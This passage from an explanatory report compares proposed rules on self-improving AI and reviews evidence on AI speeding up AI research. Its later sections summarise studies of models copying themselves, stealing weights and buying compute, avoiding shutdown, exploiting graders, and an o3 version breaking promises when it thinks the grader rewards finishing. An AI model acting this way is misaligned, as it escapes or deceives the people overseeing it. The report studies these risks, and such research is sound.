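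The scientists met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and their new statement seems to have dropped the specific clause. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose head signed the statement, reports that the signatories asked developers to provide safety assurance, governments to commit to "global verifiable behavioral red lines", and funders to invest in AI that is safe by design. According to the organisers' summary, the red lines are actions that AI must never take, and an international body should coordinate standards and verification. Neither account mentions self-improvement or copying.

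The dialogue's move to more general wording in Shanghai doesn't mean the scientists had changed their minds. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed both the Beijing and Shanghai statements, and the Shanghai statement was mainly about AI systems deceiving people. Self-improvement also came up elsewhere in Shanghai that week. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, an academic who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned at the World AI Conference that AI would develop faster once it controlled its own training, and could go beyond what humans can predict or control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published an AI risk management framework with red lines and early-warning indicators specifically for "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" and self-replication.

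The London dialogue of 2026 dealt mainly with misuse by people. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises a call for states to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. The summary doesn't mention self-improvement. The closest it comes is a warning about the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI, which the signatories placed among the challenges still ahead. Venice was apparently the last dialogue to rely on the Beijing clause, and no later one is known to have withdrawn it.

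### The Global Call: a line that nobody signed

In September 2025 the best-known campaign for red lines began at the UN General Assembly. Its appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and strongly enforced. But it doesn't specify any red lines, and it contains nothing about self-improvement.

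One of the examples in the FAQ on the campaign's website would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The website credits this to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, which must be the one from Beijing.

The campaign changed the Beijing wording in several ways. It added "significantly", which lets a system make small improvements to itself. It dropped the sentence about creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could argue that training a separate successor isn't self-improvement. The most important change was the removal of "and assistance". A closed loop could never meet the Beijing exception because it runs without human assistance, but the campaign's exception requires only explicit human authorisation, which a signed form provides. The new wording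 would therefore allow the weekend run.

The website defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", yet the example permits self-improvement in some circumstances. The two are logically consistent if the forbidden thing is *unauthorised* self-improvement, which nobody may ever allow. Even so, the phrase "red line" can sound much more absolute than the rule behind it.

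More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, former heads of state, and senior people at the leading AI companies. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has also described plans to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, as Field and colleagues recount. These positions don't contradict each other, because the campaign says it doesn't focus on endorsing any particular red line and warns that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. It leaves the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats.

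The Asilomar organisers won broad support with a vaguely worded principle, while the Global Call got a wide range of signatures by leaving the wording of a rule for later. That may be sensible for a campaign that aims to start negotiations, but nobody can cite the signatures as support for a ban on self-improving AI, with or without an exception.

The organisers are more specific about enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, and national regulators would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance. Since the launch, the campaign has held six workshops, where the same six areas of concern kept coming up. These include loss of control but don't name self-improvement.

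### The Statement on Superintelligence: a ban on the destination

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed. Among them were five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

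The statement has no rule on self-improvement. It bans superintelligence however it is built, so it permits some work that the other texts forbid and forbids some that they permit. It would allow the weekend run if the successor fell short of superintelligence, and it would ban a superintelligence that human engineers built entirely by hand, without any self-improvement. Someone who expects a closed loop to reach superintelligence quickly will think that the statement effectively bans such loops, but someone who agrees with Benthall that returns diminish could accept the statement and see no reason to stop the loop.

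The statement's prohibition is a moratorium in the sense used here because it has an end condition, but it doesn't end automatically. It is "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and strong public support, so both are necessary but may not be sufficient. The text names nobody to enforce the prohibition, or to decide whether the scientists agree and how much public support counts as strong. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement lacked details on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of agreement can motivate people to work out the details.

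That reply is partly fair. A petition is not a draft treaty, and the biologists' 1974 letter also came before anyone had worked out safeguards. But those biologists were pausing their own experiments and could see for themselves whether the pause was working, while most of the 50,000 signatories have no superintelligence project to pause.

### The Future of Life Institute in 2017 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute returned to self-improvement in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a January meeting in New Orleans and has 33 principles in five groups. Under the principle "No Reckless Architectures", AI systems "must not be designed so that they can" copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

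In 2017 the institute's wording covered systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth, and required them to be under "strict safety and control measures". The 2017 and 2026 versions both use "must" and start from the system's design. The biggest change is that the 2026 version prohibits developers from building such systems, which the 2017 version allowed as long as they controlled them.

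The scope changed as well, and in both directions. "Recursively" and "rapidly" have gone, so the new rule catches a system that can improve itself only once or only slowly. "Designed so that they can" is also broader than "designed to", because it covers a system whose design makes self-improvement possible even if that wasn't its purpose. On the other hand, the drafters added "autonomously". If people supervise and take part in each improvement, the system falls outside the 2026 clause. Under Principle 22 that same system needed strict controls. A company at stage 4 could therefore find the old wording more demanding than the new one, at least until another principle in the declaration applied to it. (One of them requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability isn't obvious.)

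The word "autonomously" applies only to self-improvement, not to self-replication, so a literal reader could conclude that the declaration forbids systems that can copy themselves even under supervision. The declaration also doesn't repeat the Beijing sentence about creating new systems. Most people would see the weekend run as autonomous self-improvement and conclude that the declaration forbids designing an agent that can do it, but a company's lawyers might reply that the agent built something else and didn't improve itself.

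This clause of the declaration has no exception for human approval and no end condition. The lack of an end condition looks deliberate, because the principle on superintelligence two entries earlier has one. It prohibits superintelligence *until* there is strong public support and scientific consensus that developers "can" build it safely. This is slightly softer than the October statement, which required consensus that it "will" be done safely. That depends not only on whether safe development is possible, but also on who does it and how carefully.

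Another principle in the declaration, that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, offers only a weak argument for an exception. Someone could argue that a company makes that choice when it hands its research over to AI. But a specific prohibition normally takes priority over a general principle, and the heading for the whole group of principles is "Keeping Humans in Charge".

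The signatories come from across the political spectrum. The website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, along with 904 other people and 313 organisations. The institute's printed version states that signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so a signature is weak evidence of support for this particular clause. The research arm of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also published its own statement supporting the spirit of the declaration, but that statement covers bargaining rights and job losses and doesn't mention self-improving AI.

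The declaration assigns no one to enforce the clause. It calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm, but these would not apply to building a self-improving system that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

Bengio has signed the Asilomar principles, the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, the Global Call and the declaration. Between them, these endorse controls, a prohibition with a consent exception, and a prohibition without one. He signed the Global Call, which specifies no line, after the much more specific Beijing statement, so the sequence doesn't clearly show his views hardening. People sign a statement if they think it will help, and their signatures are weaker evidence of how strict a rule they want than the wording might suggest.

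### The texts compared

| Text | Rule on self-improvement | Exception | Who would enforce it | What would lift it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 22, 2017 | "Strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to self-improve or self-replicate | Not needed, because the activity is allowed | Nobody named | No condition given | Controls |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | No system able to copy or improve itself, or to create equal or better systems | Explicit human approval and assistance | National regulators, with international audits | No condition given | Prohibition with a consent exception |
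| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Developers must show that systems won't cross lines such as Beijing's | Same as Beijing | National authorities, independent auditors and an international body | No condition given | Same as Beijing, with controls added |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | No AI improves another AI | None in the condition | States, then international institutions | No condition given; meant to hold for 20 years | Flat ban |
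| ControlAI brief, summary, 2025 | No "autonomous self-improvement" | None | National regulator, with criminal penalties | No condition given | Flat ban on the autonomous kind |
| ControlAI brief, detailed list, 2025 | No AI improves or develops another AI | None | National regulator, with criminal penalties | No condition given | Flat ban |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | None reported; general red lines on behaviour | None reported | An international body would coordinate | None reported | Unspecified red lines |
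| Global Call, September 2025 | None in the call; the website's example covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves | Explicit human authorisation, in the example | Treaty, national regulators and an international inspectorate | No condition given | Consent exception, in an example only |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None; prohibits developing superintelligence | None | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support, at a minimum | Moratorium on superintelligence |
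| Future of Life Institute declaration, March 2026 | No system designed so that it can self-replicate or autonomously self-improve | None | Nobody named for this clause | No condition given | Flat ban on the autonomous kind |
| IDAIS London, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | No known rule |

All the outright bans come from two campaigning organisations, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Where the scientists' dialogues addressed self-improvement directly, they allowed it with human approval and help. Only one text consists solely of a ban with a condition for ending it, and that ban is on superintelligence, so none of these documents proposes a moratorium on self-improvement as such.

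Even the outright bans differ in scope. ControlAI's summary and the 2026 declaration target AI that improves itself autonomously, while *A Narrow Path* and the brief's detailed list would also cover AI systems that help people build other AI systems.

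## What is now known about AI systems doing AI research?

AI systems are probably already speeding up AI research, although people still choose its direction. In November 2026 an outside team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Hardly any of this evidence existed when the scientists in Beijing set their red lines in March 2024.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

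The Asilomar signatories had very little AI research by AI systems to observe. By early 2017, researchers at Google had built a program that proposed designs for small neural networks, trained each one and used the scores to propose better ones. But people had chosen the building blocks, the task and the scoring method, and the program could do nothing else. Even two years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could complete only programming tasks that take a person about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

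That figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the "time horizon". METR first times human experts on a set of software tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. One of the harder tasks, which takes a human programmer about eight hours, is to speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips.

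METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls. When t equals h, p is one half.

By this measure, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in early 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of about 129 days in METR's current fit. The horizon does not measure how long an agent runs, since an agent may finish a twelve-hour task in much less time than a person.

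A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore reports an 80% horizon as well, which was only 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 50% and 80% horizons together imply a β of about 0.6, and on that curve the model would still fail about 4% of four-minute tasks. This matters because an agent that works unsupervised for a weekend has to get many small steps right or notice its mistakes.

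Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. METR reviewed the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring. METR's *Notes* also report that, in a test on a different set of coding problems, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

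Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that METR's data show exponential growth. METR revised its task set in January 2026 and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR 2026), though most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake and cut its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. These corrections are small compared with the overall rise from four minutes to 12 hours.

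A bigger problem is that the models have become too capable for the test to measure well. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it has published no horizon for several newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

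### What Anthropic measured in its own work

The time horizon measures what models can do on test problems. In June 2026 Anthropic published data on the work Claude was doing inside the company. Claude's share of newly merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The baseline is also unclear, since one passage compares 2026 with 2024 and another with 2021–2025. Output was already climbing in 2025, so the two ratios should differ. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

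Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such answers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* recounts a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%, even though the developers thought the tools had sped them up. When Anthropic relied on an earlier staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

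METR's trial is now out of date too. When METR (2026) repeated it with newer tools, developers tended to withhold the tasks they expected AI to help with most, and some of the keenest AI users did not take part. METR concluded that its new estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low. Measuring how well programmers work without AI is getting harder because fewer of them are willing to work without it.

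Anthropic has an objective test of how well its models can speed up AI training code. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result doesn't mean real training would speed up that much, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The models' results can still be compared fairly because they all started with the same code. The test covers only work where a person sets the goal and a computer can check the answer.

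To test whether Claude could also choose what to do next, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

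Those were all moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming both percentages hold in general, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were poor. The test shows that Claude can often rescue a session that is going wrong, but would usually make things worse if it took over from a researcher who was doing well.

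### Results outside Anthropic

OpenAI's evidence is similar. OpenAI announced in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

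The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier" because AI agents perform unevenly across research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Agents evidently still fail at many jobs that last an afternoon, even though they can do some that last several days. Results also varied by type of work: the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a model after training).

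*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used these internal data to challenge forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons people extrapolate from METR's work are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found on its own tasks and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison isn't quite fair to METR, which has not measured the newest models, so the inflated numbers are other people's projections from general test scores. But Naam is right that real research is messier than a test task, and that anyone who takes a twelve-hour horizon to mean a model can replace a researcher for a day and a half will be badly wrong.

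Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, which require a model to gather context and use tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the October round, scoring 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although they included the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of tests. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

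Epoch AI writes about AI and doesn't train frontier models, so the test provides little evidence of how well agents write training code. It provides more evidence about planning and judgement, where its results match Anthropic's data on next steps. A company could still get a lot faster if the work that agents do well had been taking up most of its researchers' time.

### Is progress speeding up?

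METR tried to answer this question for Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data, including results for unreleased models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The public part of METR's evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates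 from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

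Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. Still, METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic had given the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

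The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI found the same acceleration on three of the four measures it checked. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models at the time, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. If Anthropic adopted this training later, its jump in late 2025 might be the same one-off gain, a year after OpenAI's. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes the *continued* fast pace mainly to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

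### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November OpenAI released data that bear on the same question. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text (a "token"). Its loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A lower L means better predictions. People also report the perplexity, e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

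OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by 2% a year in the first period and by 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training run, would have predicted a slowdown.

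OpenAI's data show how good the models were but not who did the work, so they can't show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation fairly well. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code was small.

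Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If other companies publish theirs, outsiders will be able to see whether the bend of early 2026 was unique to OpenAI.

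### What the drafters could have known

| Date | Document | What AI could do at the time | What outsiders could read about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar Principle 22 | Search for designs of small networks within limits set by people | Papers on that kind of search |
| March 2024 | IDAIS Beijing | Four-minute software tasks | Scores on individual tests, but no trend in task length |
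| September–October 2024 | IDAIS Venice; *A Narrow Path* | Reproduce the results of about a fifth of the papers in one test | The same, plus the first reasoning model |
| 2025 | ControlAI's brief | Tasks of about an hour and a half, early in the year | METR's trend in task length, from March |
| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai | Speed up Anthropic's test program about threefold | METR's trend, and its trial in which AI slowed developers down |
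| September–October 2025 | Global Call; Statement on Superintelligence | Tasks of about three hours | The same |
| March 2026 | Future of Life Institute declaration | Twelve-hour tasks | METR's revised trend, and the first disputes over it |
| June–December 2026 | None of the prohibitions | Tasks of at least 16 hours; most of the code at Anthropic | Data from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's assessment and Epoch AI's work test |

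The third and fourth columns often differ greatly. METR didn't calculate the four-minute figure for March 2024 until a year later, so nobody in Beijing had it. Claude Opus 4 achieved its threefold speed-up in May 2025, but Anthropic didn't publish the number until June 2026, after all the prohibitions in the table had been published. Even the March 2026 declaration came from a meeting in January, before the release of Opus 4.6.

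METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) noted that some economic models predicted automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

### When does the loop speed itself up?

These forecasts depend on how quickly returns diminish, the point on which Yudkowsky and Benthall disagree. In a simple model, that disagreement comes down to one number. Let A be the level of AI software, and suppose that AI does the research, so effort rises in step with A. The proportional growth rate of A is then

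g = k·A^(a−b)

where a is the return to added research effort, b is how fast ideas get harder to find, and k sets the starting pace. If a is larger than b, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If b is larger, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so it divides the time to the next doubling by the same amount. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

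| a − b | Each doubling takes | First five doublings | Sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 46 months | 6 months |
| 0 | As long as the last | 60 months | 12 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 81 months | 24 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under eight years. That is impossible, so the formula must stop holding before then, for example because software reaches a physical limit on its efficiency.

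Economists usually estimate the ratio a/b, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. (If b is 1, a ratio of 1.2 gives the first row of the table.) The range is wide enough to include both a gradual slowdown and an explosion in progress. It is also based on the history of human research, which may be a poor guide to research by AI.

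METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter either. A doubling of the pace could mean that AI has raised k once and progress will continue at a new steady rate, or that a exceeds b and the pace will keep rising. Nostalgebraist reads OpenAI's scores as rising along one straight line before 2024 and a steeper one afterwards, which looks like a single increase in the pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that sustaining a doubled pace of AI progress would imply a much larger increase in the productivity of research labour. Total capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, because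 software progress grows only with the square root of labour productivity. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain that pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but METR has learned to distrust self-reports of this kind. Each step of Cotra's argument is reasonable, but the result depends on the initial estimate that the pace has doubled, and the squaring magnifies most of the uncertainty in that estimate.

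The main objection to an explosion, which also rests on Cotra's square root, is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, a rise in A adds only half as much to the exponent, which becomes a/2 − b. With a at 1.2 and b at 1, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.4, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. The objection is stronger if clever planning can't replace experiments at all. If 30% of a project consists of waiting for training runs, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it only 3.3 times faster. Anthropic has already hit a similar limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

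The usual reply is that better software makes experiments need less computing. A company that halves the computing needed for a training run can do twice as many runs on the same chips. If all the gains carried over, the supply of experiments would also rise with A, and the exponent would go back to 0.2. Companies also keep buying chips, which lets them run more experiments.

How much automated research can speed up AI progress depends on where the gains come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This result somewhat favors automation, because an agent can choose data by trying many small variations and keeping what works. But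 Patel and Han also argue that the main value of new designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which benefits only companies with the chips to run them. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the split may differ for frontier models.

A shortage of computing power has not yet stopped AI research from accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic, which is trying to automate AI research, redacted the analysis behind that finding, so the company holds the best evidence on whether a lack of chips will slow the acceleration.

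## What is now known about whether safeguards hold?

Safeguards on today's AI systems often work, but some have failed badly at what Principle 22 would require of them. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on another company, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Two months later OpenAI shelved a new model because it did poorly in the company's own safety tests.

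### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Principle 22 covered copying as well as self-improvement, and copying is much easier to test. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described the best-known early experiment in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They connected two openly released language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to a program that let them run commands on a computer. They told each model to copy itself on that computer and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded only if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

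The Llama system did this in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen system in 9 of 10. Neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the system responded to possible interference from another program by shutting down the program that was running its own model.

Whether this experiment crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. On the loose reading of the Beijing clause, nobody broke it, because people had ordered the copying and supplied both the computer and the model's files. The strict reading treats the ability alone as a violation, and the experiment is decent evidence of one. The researchers also had a system copy itself just before it shut down, but they had written the code that ordered it to. Pan and colleagues wrote that the Asilomar principles warn that self-replication and self-improvement are enough for AI to outsmart humanity, but Principle 22 contains no such prediction.

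Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and 11 succeeded in replicating themselves. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. It succeeded in 10% of trials, while a model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models and found that they could do only a few of the steps needed to copy themselves. The Fudan team attributed the difference to the program around the model. Theirs made the model plan three steps ahead, and the companies had not published enough about their own programs for a comparison. That may be part of the explanation, but the Fudan test also left out a big obstacle for closed models, which would first have to steal their own weights. The team chose open models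 because a copy of a system that depends on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI switches them off.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, included that obstacle in RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They test whether a model can obtain its weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto it and stay there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

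AISI still thought that a model was unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and a real system would have to complete them one after another without anyone noticing. If each of the four stages worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, a system would get through all four about 13% of the time. (It could try again, but every failed attempt might alert someone.)

The two teams also disagree about what models do without being asked. Pan and colleagues described cases where a system noticed that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Nine months later, AISI wrote that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The Fudan researchers had built the scenario for the purpose, so their cases show that such behaviour is possible but very little about how common it is.

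All these results are old. AISI's published scores stop in the third quarter of 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks. AISI has since found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone is doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. The best agents of late 2026 could therefore probably install an openly released model on a poorly defended computer. It's less clear that a leading closed model could copy itself, because it would have to get an enormous file off its developer's servers and then find enough expensive chips to run it.

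Securing model weights does not restrict access to open models, since anyone can download them. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones.

### How training can produce the wrong aim

A replication test measures what a system can do, but not what it tends to do, which depends on its training. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it may instead learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

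Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards some behaviour X while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, Y. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

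gap = R(grader wants X, leadership wants Y) − R(grader wants Y, leadership wants X)

where R is how often the model does X. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 1, one that always sides with the leadership has a gap of −1, and one that doesn't care has a gap of zero. It would have been simpler to state the grader's wishes in the prompt, but a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The researchers set two parties against each other because a model that learns only that the grader likes X might reasonably guess that users like X too.

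The experiments began with trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

In the next test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task.

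| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time, so believing that honesty would score well made it behave far better. That is good news for a developer who can check everything the model does, but alarming for anyone else, because the good behaviour may last only as long as the model thinks someone is grading it.

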